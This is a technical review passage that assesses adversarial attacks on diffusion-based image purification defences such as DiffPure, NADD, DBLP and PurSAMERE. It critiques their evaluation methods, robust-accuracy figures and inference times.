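BPDA is a weak attack on diffusion purifiers. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA and 46.84% under their own attack. Researchers had treated BPDA as the strongest test of a purifier for several years after it broke PixelDefend.

With the identity function as its stand-in, BPDA assumes that any small change to the input reappears unchanged in the purified image. A calculation in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, which its designers used to check their gradients, makes it possible to see how wrong this is. Suppose that a single pixel-like quantity varies across natural images as a Gaussian with variance v. Taking the noising step into account, the purifier passes on a small change multiplied by

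αv / (1 − α + αv).

At DiffPure's noise level, α is about 0.90. If v = 1, the factor is 0.90, and BPDA's assumption is nearly right. If v = 0.01, the factor is 0.08, and BPDA overestimates the effect of the change twelvefold. Real images are not Gaussian, but they vary much more in broad patterns of light and dark than in fine texture. The purifier therefore preserves broad changes and removes most fine ones. An ordinary classifier is sensitive to fine patterns, so BPDA uses much of its budget on changes that the purifier removes before they reach the classifier.

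A better stand-in would have to imitate the purifier itself, and Kang and colleagues note that one is hard to find for such a complicated process. Wang and colleagues still list BPDA with the identity function as ineffective against diffusion purifiers.

BPDA can even hide differences between defences. GDMP, a method related to DiffPure, guides each denoising step towards the input image to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance and with two kinds of guidance, one based on squared pixel differences and the other on structural similarity.

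| GDMP on CIFAR-10 | Clean | BPDA | PGD, surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared differences | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance with structural similarity loses almost all of its robustness under the stronger attack. Guidance keeps the purified image close to the input, including the part that the attacker added. A designer who saw only the first two columns would choose structural similarity, because there it gains six points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robustness.

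### Where the remaining robustness comes from

The first explanation of DiffPure was that noise drowns out the attacker's pattern and the diffusion model then restores a natural image. *ADBM* disputes the premise that attacked and clean images become nearly indistinguishable at the noise levels used. It retrains the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images into clean ones, which raised robust accuracy by 4.4 points on average.

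Liu and colleagues attribute most of DiffPure's robustness to randomness. In their view, DiffPure mainly keeps the attacker from finding an effective attack direction and has only a limited ability to remove a perturbation once it is there. Consistent with this, an experiment in the original DiffPure paper found that robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when the random denoising steps were replaced with deterministic ones, leaving only the initial noise random.

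However, that comparison used the weak adjoint gradients. *ADBM* runs a similar comparison with exact gradients and 100 denoising steps. Robust accuracy was 45.83% with the random sampler and 41.21% with a deterministic one, so randomness in the denoising steps adds about five points against the better attack, not the 31 it seemed to add earlier. Most of the apparent benefit came from disrupting an attack that already had poor gradients.

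A third account concerns compression. Liu Yuezhang and Xue-Xin Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, found that purified images lie further from the clean originals than the attacked images do, which counts against the idea that purification restores the original. For any fixed set of noise draws, however, the purifier maps neighbouring inputs closer together, and the amount of compression correlated with the remaining robustness. With the draws fixed, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved by about 24 points. No real attacker could know the draws in advance, so this figure helps explain the defence but does not predict its accuracy in use. The Gaussian calculation above shows the same effect in a simple form, since every factor in it is less than one.

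Kassis and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that none of this can be relied on. The denoising network has errors that an attacker can exploit by averaging exact gradients over many purifications, which raises the probability that the purifier produces an image with the wrong label. They describe the attack as changing the network's weights, which is misleading because the weights stay fixed and only the images passing through them change. The argument shows that a gradient attack optimises the right quantity, but not how far it can get within a given budget. The roughly 40% robust accuracy that remains when predictions are decided by vote suggests that the budget still matters.

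### Low-frequency attacks outside the usual budget

Some of the lowest figures for DiffPure come from attacks that do not respect the limit of 8/255 per pixel value. Kassis and colleagues built one from filters. A filter replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of its neighbours, and their attack optimises a separate set of weights for every pixel, chains several filters together and adds a direct change δ before the first one. The result is a smooth, low-frequency alteration. In place of ε they limit LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look that a neural network computes. The attack minimises

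classifier term + c · max(LPIPS − 0.05, 0),

where the first term falls as the wrong label gains on the right one, and the second is zero as long as the picture stays within the limit.

This exploits a weakness in the purifier, because broad changes survive the noise far better than fine ones. Even with a vote of 128 copies, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 2.73% with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger. On ImageNet, with a vote of eight, it was 0.00% with each of three classifiers. In the 2026 tests of *TARO*, a low-frequency attack also reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 0.0%.

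These results aren't comparable with the 45.83% from *ADBM*, because the attacker is allowed to change pixel values by much more than 8/255. A static network may do no better against this attack. When Kassis and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy was 0.78%. LPIPS is only one measure of visible change, and Kassis and colleagues took the threshold of 0.05 from earlier work instead of testing it on people. Wang and colleagues also report that their own attack is more effective than this one at the same LPIPS limit.

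### What the purifier's defenders can reply

DiffPure does worse than static networks on the standard test. Its robust accuracy is about 46% with 100 extra network calls per prediction, while the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench reaches 73.71% with a single pass and has higher clean accuracy. The best argument for purification is that this test favours adversarial training, which prepares a network for the same attack that the evaluator uses.

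The first paper tested three kinds of attack. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes kept 49.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes, 19.2% under ℓ2 changes and 4.8% under small spatial distortions. DiffPure, which involves no training on attacks, kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%. DiffPure's figures relied on adjoint gradients and are surely too high. But fast versions of DiffPure still averaged about 49% over three kinds of attack under the stronger evaluation in *ADBM*, which also found purification much more robust than adversarial training against attacks absent from training.

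Purification also works without retraining the classifier, which is useful when the classifier is large or belongs to someone else. On ImageNet, DiffPure also had higher clean accuracy than adversarial training, with similar robust accuracy. Lee and Kim measured 71.48% clean and 38.71% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier, against 63.86% and 39.11% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. That would be a good trade where slower inference is acceptable. However, their ImageNet attack had only 20 steps. Under a later 100-step attack by Kassis and colleagues, DiffPure with a different classifier had a robust accuracy of 29.69%, even with a vote over eight purified copies.

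Defenders can also argue that few real attackers have the weights of both the purifier and the classifier. DiffPure kept 85.42% accuracy against Square Attack, which relies on queries, and *ADBM* treats query and transfer attacks as the more practical threat. The white-box figure may understate robustness for an operator who keeps the system private and limits the number of queries.

Wang and colleagues tested this argument in July 2026. They used ordinary PGD with averaged gradients to craft images against one public diffusion purifier, then tried the images on other purifiers without first querying those purifiers or adjusting the images further. At a budget of only 4/255, the images produced a wrong label 80.4% of the time on average. Transferred images had no effect on DiffPure in 2022 because they were crafted against a classifier with no purifier.

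The average covers filters and JPEG compression as well as diffusion purifiers, so it is not a figure for DiffPure alone. The attacker also had the exact classifier used with every purifier in the test. Keeping the purifier secret gave little protection under those conditions, but the attack would be harder to carry out if the defender also kept the classifier secret.

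## Faster purifiers of 2025 and 2026

DiffPure takes seconds per image, and its designers ruled out using it in real time. From 2025, several teams made inference time a main result. The time for one image is roughly

number of runs × denoising steps per run × time per step,

and the new designs mostly reduce the first two factors. They are clearly faster than DiffPure. Their robustness is harder to judge, because of the four fast diffusion purifiers below, only NADD comes with attacks that clearly used gradients through the whole purifier.

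### Time per image

Three papers give times for ImageNet images. *NADD* used 256 × 256 images and one H100 GPU. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same image size and lists two RTX 3090 GPUs. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) does not specify its hardware. Dashes mark purifiers that a paper did not time.

| Seconds per ImageNet image | H100 (NADD) | RTX 3090 (blur and super-resolution) | Not named (DBLP) |
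|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 4.13 | 13.3 | about 53 |
| GDMP | — | 62.8 | about 43 |
| Lee and Kim's own purifier | 15.88 with one run, 46.98 with eight | 32.4 | — |
| MimicDiffusion, a guided purifier | — | 146.1 | — |
| OSCP, an earlier distilled purifier | — | — | about 0.8 |
| The new purifier | 1.08 | 1.1 | about 0.2 |

NADD's main reported result is a 47-fold cut in inference time relative to the eight-run version of Lee and Kim's purifier, which takes 620 steps in all. The measured times give a factor of 43.5, and the 47 seems to come from rounding NADD's 1.08 seconds down to one. NADD is 3.8 times as fast as DiffPure, almost entirely because it takes 29 steps instead of 100, since each step takes about 0.04 seconds in both.

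An appendix to *NADD* gives different times, 1.2 seconds per ImageNet image at a "diffusion time step" of 10 and 12.3 seconds at 100. If those are step counts, 29 steps should take about 3.5 seconds. The appendix doesn't specify the processor, so slower hardware may explain the difference.

The three times for DiffPure differ by a factor of 13, so speedups from different papers can't be compared. DBLP is about 265 times as fast as DiffPure in its own comparison, which lists 53 seconds for DiffPure, but the DiffPure paper reports 17 seconds on a V100. The teams must have used different code or settings as well as different hardware, because GDMP is faster than DiffPure in one column and almost five times slower in another.

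On 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images, Dai and colleagues measured an inference time of 0.07 seconds for their purifier and 0.6 seconds for DiffPure. The DiffPure time is probably an average over a batch, because Kassis and colleagues measured 5.29 seconds for a single image on an A100.

### Taking fewer steps

NADD uses EDM, a newer family of diffusion models that needs fewer than 40 steps. It also starts from far more noise than DiffPure. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a standard deviation of 16, compared with about 0.3 for DiffPure on a similar scale. That would normally destroy the picture, so NADD pulls the image back towards the input after each step:

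new image = (1 − w) · denoised image + w · (input + u)

Here u is a random offset with a length between 0.75 and 1.0. It is meant to place the output in a ring around the input, close enough to show the same object but far enough away that the attacker's change doesn't return. The correction stops once the noise level falls below a threshold (0.585 on CIFAR-10), and the last steps denoise without it. When the correction ran to the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the purifier rebuilt the attacked image.

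With the published settings, w stays around 0.9 or higher, so each corrected step returns mostly the input and its offset. The first such step therefore removes most of the heavy starting noise, which would explain why raising the starting noise level hardly affected clean accuracy. It did affect robust accuracy, which peaked at a level of 16.

*MANI-Pure* uses five denoising steps, compared with DiffPure's 100. It uses a Fourier transform to split the image into broad and fine patterns, and adds more noise to the weaker patterns, where attacks tend to put their changes. During denoising, it copies the strength of the broad patterns back from the input. This may be a weakness, since the low-frequency attacks that defeated DiffPure change those patterns. The paper doesn't report inference time per image, but five steps would take about 0.2 seconds at DiffPure's time per step on an H100.

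Dai and colleagues first blur the image. On ImageNet, their filter replaces each pixel value with the average of its 14 neighbours in a three-by-five block. A diffusion model for super-resolution, which turns coarse images into sharp ones, then restores the detail in 15 steps. The blur alone takes about 0.003 seconds.

### Distillation

Distillation goes further by training a new network to jump to the end of the denoising chain. DBLP builds on consistency models, which learn a function f with the property

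f(xₜ, t) = f(xₛ, s) for any two points on the same denoising path.

Every point on the path leads to the same clean endpoint, so one call can replace many steps. A few calls usually produce a better image than one.

An ordinary consistency model would lead an attacked image back to the attacked image, since that is where its path began. Huang and colleagues change the path. Let z be the clean image in the compressed form that the model works on, a the attacker's change and αₜ the share of the image's variance left at noise level t, with T the noisiest level. The training points are

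z̃ₜ = √αₜ · z + √(1−αₜ) · noise + bₜ · a, with bₜ = α_T(1−αₜ) / (√αₜ(1−α_T)).

At t = T, b equals √α_T, so the point is a noisy version of the full attacked image. At t = 0, b is zero, so only the clean image remains. The network learns to follow this path, so users don't need to know a.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, a public image generator, for 20,000 iterations. They also gave the network the outlines of objects in the incoming image, extracted at several levels of blur. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 73.5% with the usual consistency loss and 75.6% with the new one. Leaving out the outlines reduced accuracy from 75.6% to 74.2%.

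Training DBLP requires examples of a, which Huang and colleagues generated with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 against a ResNet-50 classifier. Their main ImageNet test uses the same attack, budget and classifier. DBLP therefore lacks part of purification's usual advantage, which is that the defender need not prepare for a particular attack.

### Accuracy, and where the attack gradients came from

The next table includes the deterministic purifier from *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026). The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet unless a cell gives another. Accuracies are in per cent, and a dash marks a figure missing from a paper's main results.

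| Purifier | Attack gradients | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | BPDA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| NADD | exact, whole purifier | 90.22 | 59.52 | 71.09 | 85.24 | — |
| DBLP | not stated | 94.8 | 58.4 (attack not named) | — | — | — |
| Blur and super-resolution | diffusion part only | 92.54 | 80.86 | 82.02 | 81.24 | 0.07 |
| MANI-Pure | not stated | 92.57 | 61.32 | 78.69 | — | — |
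| PurSAMERE | identity stand-in | 85.68 | — | — | 69.08 | — |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | |
| NADD | exact, whole purifier | 76.23 | — | 44.23 | — | 1.08 |
| DBLP | not stated | 78.2 | 75.6 | 74.8 | — | 0.2 |
| Blur and super-resolution | diffusion part only | 75.28 | 66.87 | 67.61 (at 8/255) | — | 1.1 |
| MANI-Pure, with CLIP as classifier | not stated | 73.10 | 67.30 | 68.90 | 67.30 | — |

The one purifier attacked with exact gradients has by far the lowest robust accuracy on ImageNet, but this does not show that it is the weakest.

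NADD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies widely with the attack, from 85.24% under BPDA to 71.09% under AutoAttack and 59.52% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws. Only the last figure is a useful upper bound. *NADD* claims to beat adversarial training based on the AutoAttack result, as the best comparable adversarially trained network scored 63.38%. Under the worst-case rule, NADD's score is 59.52%, which is lower.

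The claimed ImageNet record of 44.23% has a similar problem. *NADD* compares it with 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 38.71% for DiffPure, and labels all three as AutoAttack results. Dai and colleagues list both baseline figures as results of PGD with averaged gradients. If NADD was tested with AutoAttack and the baselines with PGD, the two-point lead is weak evidence that NADD is more robust. The record also holds only against older adversarially trained networks, since the leading ImageNet entry on RobustBench reaches 59.68% at the same budget.

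DBLP's results on ImageNet look as if the attack targeted the classifier without the purifier. PGD at 4/255 lowers accuracy only from 78.2% to 75.6%. Doubling the budget to 8/255 and the number of steps to 200 lowers it only to 74.2%, and such a small drop from a larger budget is a standard warning sign of a weak attack. Huang and colleagues also tried Diff-PGD, which passes its images through a diffusion model while crafting them. At 8/255, it lowered accuracy to 63.0% in only ten steps, 11 points below the result for ordinary PGD. An attack that takes diffusion into account and has full gradients through DBLP would probably lower accuracy further.

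On CIFAR-10, DBLP has a robust accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.2% for a fast version of DiffPure and 47.7% for ADBM. The DiffPure and ADBM figures come from exact-gradient attacks, but Huang and colleagues don't name the attack they used on DBLP, so its lead of more than ten points is hard to interpret.

Dai and colleagues report that their code for the blur overwrites values in place, which stops the software from computing a gradient, so they attacked only the diffusion part. They present the blocked gradient as an advantage of the defence. But averaging 14 neighbours is a linear operation whose exact gradient is 1/14 for each neighbour, so an attacker can rewrite the filter in a few lines of code, or use BPDA.

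In one of their preliminary tests, converting AutoAttack images to whole-number colour values and back also restored the correct label for about 38% of them. This suggests that many AutoAttack images lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any processing restores the correct label. The blur alone kept 55.85% accuracy at 8/255, probably for the same reason.

MANI-Pure's high figures depend on the classifier. With CLIP, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 94.14% to 91.02% under PGD. With an ordinary WideResNet, it drops from 92.57% to 61.32%. DiffPure shows the same pattern in those experiments, losing one point with CLIP and 33 with the WideResNet. PGD reduces CLIP's accuracy to 2.15% without a purifier, so a failed attack on the combined system is a more likely explanation than CLIP's own robustness. BPDA, which is normally weak against diffusion purifiers, also reduced accuracy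 further than PGD did with CLIP, to 88.67%. *MANI-Pure* claims the top robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard, but the leaderboard does not accept randomised purifiers.

### Shorter purifiers are cheaper to attack

Fast inference also makes evaluation cheaper. Suppose an evaluator attacks 512 ImageNet pictures with 20 steps and 20 draws, the settings that *NADD* used for PGD, and a backward pass takes one to two times as long as a forward pass. Attacking one picture at a time on one processor would take:

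| Purifier | Seconds per prediction | One picture | 512 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, eight runs | 46.98 | 10–16 hours | 223–334 days |
| DiffPure | 4.13 | 55–83 minutes | 20–29 days |
| NADD | 1.08 | 14–22 minutes | 5–8 days |
| DBLP | 0.2 | 3–4 minutes | 23–34 hours |

Batches would shorten all of these times. The estimates use the papers' own inference times, so the last row rests on unknown hardware.

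Memory matters as much as time. Memory limits forced Lee and Kim to attack longer purifiers through a shortened copy. NADD's chain is short enough for ordinary backpropagation through every step, so the evaluator needs neither a shortened copy nor code that recomputes intermediate images, in which Kassis and colleagues found faults.

A university group should therefore easily be able to run a full-gradient attack on DBLP. The adaptive attacks on MANI-Pure are also easy to strengthen. *MANI-Pure* justifies using ten attack steps by showing that more steps hardly change robust accuracy. This shows only that running the same attack for longer doesn't help, which would also be true if its gradients were poor.

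### Does robustness survive the loss of steps?

Most of DiffPure's denoising steps seem to add little robustness. The clearest evidence comes from the exact-gradient tests in *ADBM*. Cutting the steps from 100 to five lowered robust accuracy by less than four points, a drop that could be mostly sampling error, and cutting to one step made no further difference.

NADD uses 29 steps on ImageNet and a similarly short chain on CIFAR-10, where its robust accuracy under PGD is 59.52%, against 46.84% for DiffPure. It also uses a different diffusion model, a correction step and more noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps. The result does show that a short chain can do well when its designers attack it with full gradients. Their attack wasn't tailored to the correction step, and *NADD* leaves tailored attacks to future work.

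Dai and colleagues varied the number of steps directly, under AutoAttack at 8/255 on ImageNet:

| Denoising steps | Seconds | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 74.81% | 65.30% |
| 15 | 1.1 | 75.28% | 67.61% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 76.20% | 68.13% |

Increasing computing time tenfold raises clean accuracy by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 2.8 points. Huang and colleagues also report that extra steps slightly improve robustness but greatly increase computing time. Neither test used gradients through the whole purifier, so both trends agree with the findings of *ADBM* but add little evidence for them.

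### Removing the randomness

PurSAMERE takes a different route. Its result is fixed for a given image, so an attacker has nothing to average and an evaluator doesn't have to choose between one try, ten tries or a vote. It looks for a nearby image x that a diffusion-type model can restore well after noise, by minimising

R(x; σ) = E‖ξ + σ · s(x + σξ; σ)‖²,

where ξ is random noise, σ its level, and s a network that plays the same role as in DiffPure. If the network can identify the added noise exactly, the two terms cancel. Hoang and colleagues show that, for small σ, a low R favours peaks of the data distribution, where they expect classifiers to be more reliable. They also search for a point where R stays low nearby, because an isolated dip may just be an error in the network. Four noise samples per level, with fixed seeds, replace the expectation.

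PurSAMERE is deterministic but not fast. It computes two gradients at each of 232 noise levels, with four noise samples per gradient, for a total of 1,856 forward and 1,856 backward passes per image. DiffPure needs 100 forward passes on CIFAR-10. The main results don't include inference times in seconds. If the networks were the same size, one attack step on PurSAMERE with BPDA would take about as much computation as an exact-gradient step on DiffPure averaged over 20 random draws, so an evaluator would save no computation by not having to average.

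Hoang and colleagues tested three limits on the ℓ2 distance the purifier may move an image. They trained the classifier on both ordinary and purified images. All attacks in the table use 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

| Largest move | Clean | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

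The largest move works best against the adaptive attack, although the smallest would look best if only the non-adaptive attack were used. With 200 steps on 1,000 images, BPDA left accuracy at 67.9% at the largest setting, so a longer search of the same kind changed little.

The attacker knew the seeds but not the purifier's true gradient, so BPDA used the gradient of the identity function instead. This assumes that the purifier leaves small changes untouched. The assumption is crude here, because the attacker can change the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.74 at this budget, while the purifier can move it by up to 3. The approximation probably gets worse as the purifier's limit grows, so some of the rise from 48% to 69% may come from a weaker attack.

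The comparison with other defences also favours PurSAMERE. Hoang and colleagues compare its average of 66.23% over three kinds of attack with 53.5% for ADBM. They describe the attack on ADBM as BPDA, but it used exact gradients. BPDA is a much weaker attack on diffusion purifiers, so mixing the two can reverse a ranking. A fairer test of PurSAMERE would differentiate through its search or average the gradients over its intermediate images. Croce and colleagues used gradient averaging to break the purifier of Shi and colleagues, which also searches for a better image.

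### Compressors with realistic output

Image compression can also serve as purification. The defender compresses the image, decompresses it and classifies the result, which takes one pass through an encoder and a decoder instead of a chain of denoising steps. *Keep It Real* tests how the choice of compressor affects robustness. Some compressors are designed only to keep the output close to the original, and they blur any detail they can't store. Others are also designed for realism, meaning that their outputs, as a group, should be hard to distinguish from natural photographs. These compressors fill in plausible detail, such as new leaf texture where compression discarded the original.

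The experiments attacked each compressor in several ways:

- PGD with gradients through the compressor.
- BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in.
- BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compressor.
- An attack that tries to make the compressor distort the image as much as possible.
- For compressors with adjustable realism, an attack that takes its gradients from another realism setting.

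Attacks had ten steps by default. The compressors are deterministic, so there was no averaging. The table gives accuracy with a ResNet-50 under the most effective attack. MRIC was tested only against PGD.

| Compressor | Realism | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRIC | low | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
| MRIC | high | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |
| CRDR | low | 16.30% | 8.60% | 4.10% |
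| CRDR | high | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |
| Hyperprior | low | 0.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| HiFiC, the realistic version of Hyperprior | high | 11.83% | 6.65% | 1.80% |
| ELIC | low | 16.43% | 4.98% | 0.34% |
| JPEG | low | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |

Realism helps in every pair. MRIC and CRDR are the best evidence because each is a single network with adjustable realism, while Hyperprior and HiFiC are separate models. At 4/255, MRIC reaches 39.00%, about the same as an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (39.11%), although that network faced a different attack.

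*Keep It Real* argues that the advantage is not due to misleading gradients, and reports that it persisted under stronger attacks built for particular models. But a ten-step attack is still a short search, and the detail a compressor invents could make successful adversarial images harder to find without making them rarer. High realism also gives little protection against larger changes. At 16/255, no compressor kept more than 8% accuracy with the ResNet-50, and the best kept 2.46% with a vision transformer.

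The study left diffusion-based compressors out of its main comparison because evaluating them at scale would have taken too much computation. Restricting the comparison to single-pass models made it feasible to test several designs against several attacks at three budgets.

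## A defence that reports the attacker's time

*Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (Yeh, Yu and Lu, 2025) presents slow attacks as a benefit, though evaluators usually treat them as an obstacle to measuring robustness. Its purifier runs two diffusion processes on every image, partly to make adaptive attacks slower. Beside each robust accuracy, the paper lists the attack time, the seconds an attacker needs to craft one adversarial image. The strongest attack in the paper takes six times as long against this defence as against DiffPure, but the gain in robust accuracy is too small to distinguish from chance.

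### The opposite adversarial path

PGD changes an image in small steps that raise the loss for its true label y. Reversing the sign lowers the loss instead:

xₖ = Π( xₖ₋₁ − α · sign ∇L(xₖ₋₁, y) )

Yeh and colleagues call the resulting series of images the opposite adversarial path. When they moved CIFAR-10 images along it before testing an undefended network, robust accuracy rose from 0.18% with no steps to 83.64% with three and 99.86% with ten. Each step uses the true label, which the classifier is supposed to find, so this procedure isn't a defence.

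They therefore trained a purifier to imitate the steps without access to the label. It receives an attacked image and learns to output the clean image moved K steps along the opposite path. Their network is DISCO, an existing purifier that predicts each pixel's clean colour from the features around it. The table gives robust accuracy for a different classifier in each column.

| Opposite steps K | PGD on the classifier alone | AutoAttack on the classifier alone | BPDA |
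|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.13% | 85.00% | 47.37% |
| 1 | 86.10% | 88.79% | 56.34% |
| 3 | 82.02% | 86.14% | 59.94% |
| 7 | 56.21% | 69.04% | 52.31% |

Yeh and colleagues chose one step (K = 1), which does best in both non-adaptive tests, but three steps do better under BPDA, the only adaptive attack in the table.

The one-path version of the defence adds this purifier, g, to DiffPure's 100 denoising steps. After each step, it moves the image x 0.25% of the way to the purifier's output by adding 0.0025 · (g(x) − x). If that output stayed the same, the 100 moves would cover about 22% of the distance to it.

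The two-path version grew out of an idealised test, in which a second diffusion process started from the clean image and pulled the first one towards it. Clean accuracy was 93.5% and robust accuracy 93.0%. A real defender has no clean image, so the defence makes a substitute by changing colours:

1. Keep ten training pictures, one per class, each moved along the opposite path using its known label.
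2. Find the one whose colours are closest to those of the incoming image, and recolour a copy of the incoming image to match.
3. Purify the incoming image and the recoloured copy in separate diffusion processes.
4. Give the purified copy the colours of the purified original.
5. Repeat the procedure with half as much noise, and classify the result.

### Non-adaptive and adaptive results

The next table combines the main CIFAR-10 results from the non-adaptive and adaptive tests. The budget is 8/255 throughout.

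| Attack | Defence | Clean | Robust | Attack time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone | DiffPure | 88.15% | 87.71% | — |
| | one-path version | 90.46% | 89.06% | — |
| BPDA with EOT | DiffPure | 92.38% | 80.92% | 593 s |
| | two-path version | 92.08% | 81.25% | 6,881 s |
| PGD with EOT | DiffPure | 96.88% | 46.88% | 3,633 s |
| | two-path version | 100% | 53.12% | 22,722 s |
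| DiffAttack | DiffPure | 89.02% | 46.88% | — |
| | two-path version | 95.31% | 93.75% | 20,397 s |

DiffPure's accuracy falls by less than half a point under the non-adaptive attack and by 50 points under PGD. Yeh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results don't allow the same comparison for the new defence, because they cover the one-path version only under non-adaptive attacks and the two-path version only under adaptive ones.

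Under BPDA, the two defences are 0.3 points apart. This is no sign of a real difference, because each figure is an average over 15 samples of 200 images, and accuracy varied by about 3.5 points between samples. BPDA is also a weak attack on diffusion purifiers. Even with adjoint gradients in place of the usual identity approximation, Yeh and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy at 80.92%, almost the same as the 81.40% its designers had reported under BPDA.

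PGD is the more informative test, but it used very few images. All four PGD accuracies are multiples of 1/64, and Yeh and colleagues used samples of 64 images in their AutoAttack tests. If the PGD test also used 64 images, DiffPure classified 30 correctly under attack and the new defence 34. Each accuracy would then have a standard error of about six percentage points, as large as the gap between them. The accuracies would also fit a sample of 32, in which case the gap is two images. Yeh and colleagues cite sample size and random seeds as a main reason their defence's lead looks larger under adaptive attacks than under non-adaptive ones.

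The 93.75% robust accuracy under DiffAttack should not count as an adaptive result. Kang and colleagues designed that attack for a purifier with one diffusion path, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that it computes gradients along only one of the two paths in their defence. It lowered accuracy by one image in 64, although it ran for more than five and a half hours per image. PGD reduced robust accuracy to 53.12%, which is the figure to quote.

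Attacks with incomplete gradients have produced similar scores before. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a defence that builds its output from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original evaluation computed no meaningful gradient through the guidance. When they included that gradient, they measured 25.78% robust accuracy, even when the defence took a vote over 128 purified copies.

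Some of the older defences in the comparison also have outdated scores. Yeh and colleagues list 79.21% for the anti-adversary layer and 70.01% for ADP, even though they cite Croce and colleagues, who had attacked both again and found no significant improvement over static defences. Carlini and colleagues say that later papers should report a defence's accuracy under the strongest known attack, and that a higher original result is wrong.

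### Finer gradient steps

The same paper has a useful finding about how to attack DiffPure. DiffPure's original code computes its adjoint gradients in one call that covers the whole purification and starts from the final image alone. Yeh and colleagues save the image after each of the 100 denoising steps and make 100 short calls. Each call starts from the correct intermediate image, so the solver's errors probably build up less. The purifier is the same in both cases.

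They compared the two methods using the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which runs two forms of APGD and averages each gradient over 20 random draws. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy, with the number of images classified correctly out of 64 in brackets.

| Dataset | One call | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.56% (49) | 64.06% (41) |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.56% (17) | 20.31% (13) |
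| ImageNet | 46.88% (30) | 28.13% (18) |

No single row is conclusive with so few images, but accuracy fell on all three datasets. In total, 24 fewer of the 192 images were classified correctly, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

AutoAttack is still too weak with the finer gradients. In the same paper, PGD reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.88%, about 17 points below the improved AutoAttack figure. Kassis and colleagues found that AutoAttack does about as well as PGD when the gradients are exact. Yeh and colleagues used their finer adjoint gradients in the adaptive tests of their own defence, and they acknowledge that these tests may overestimate its robustness because the gradients are approximate.

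### What the defender pays

The main results omit inference time, but a supplement reports it for four test images, processed two at a time on one V100. It gives the average over five runs and the spread between runs.

| Seconds | DiffPure | Two-path version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purification | 35.2 ± 0.7 | 72.8 ± 34.4 | 2.1× |
| BPDA with EOT | 2,509 ± 116 | 7,517 ± 1,970 | 3.0× |
| Attack time ÷ purification time | 71 | 103 | 1.4× |

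In the main results, the same kind of attack takes 11.6 times as long against the new defence as against DiffPure (6,881 seconds per image compared with 593). In the supplement, it takes three times as long. If the supplement's times cover all four images, they come to 1,879 seconds per image for the new defence and 627 for DiffPure, so only the DiffPure time is close to the one in the main results.

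Yeh and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their description of the defence supports the lower figure, because two paths of 100 steps followed by two of 50 make 300 network calls, three times as many as DiffPure. Two paths also take more memory, so the larger experiment may have had to use smaller batches, which would slow the attack without adding computation.

The purification time is uncertain too. The number of steps is fixed, so a spread of 34 seconds around an average of 73 suggests that something disturbed the measurement. With five runs, a 95% interval extends from about 30 to 116 seconds, which ranges from no slower than DiffPure to slightly more than three times as slow. If purification takes three times as long as DiffPure's, as the number of network calls implies, the ratio of attack time to purification time is 71, the same as for DiffPure.

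That would also agree with the theoretical analysis by Yeh and colleagues. They estimate that an adaptive attack takes about log₂T × E times as long as a prediction, where T is the number of denoising steps and E the number of random draws. For T = 100 and E = 20, that is a factor of 133. The number of paths is not in the formula because a second path doubles the time for both the attack and the prediction. They suggest adding more paths to slow the attacker further, but by their own estimate this would slow the defender in the same proportion.

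Cryptography also relies on making attacks require a lot of computation, but an extra diffusion path doesn't give the defender the advantage that a longer secret key does. Each extra bit in a well-designed key doubles the work of guessing it and adds very little to the work of using it.

The new defence also adds about 9.4 seconds of purification to every image, while the attacker spends extra time only on adversarial images. In the comparison most favourable to the defence, PGD takes an extra 19,089 seconds per adversarial image. The defender therefore spends more extra computing time than the attackers unless at least one image in about 2,000 is adversarial. With the supplement's attack times, the threshold is one in 133. An attacker who submits the same adversarial image many times has to compute it only once.

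### Attack time as a security claim

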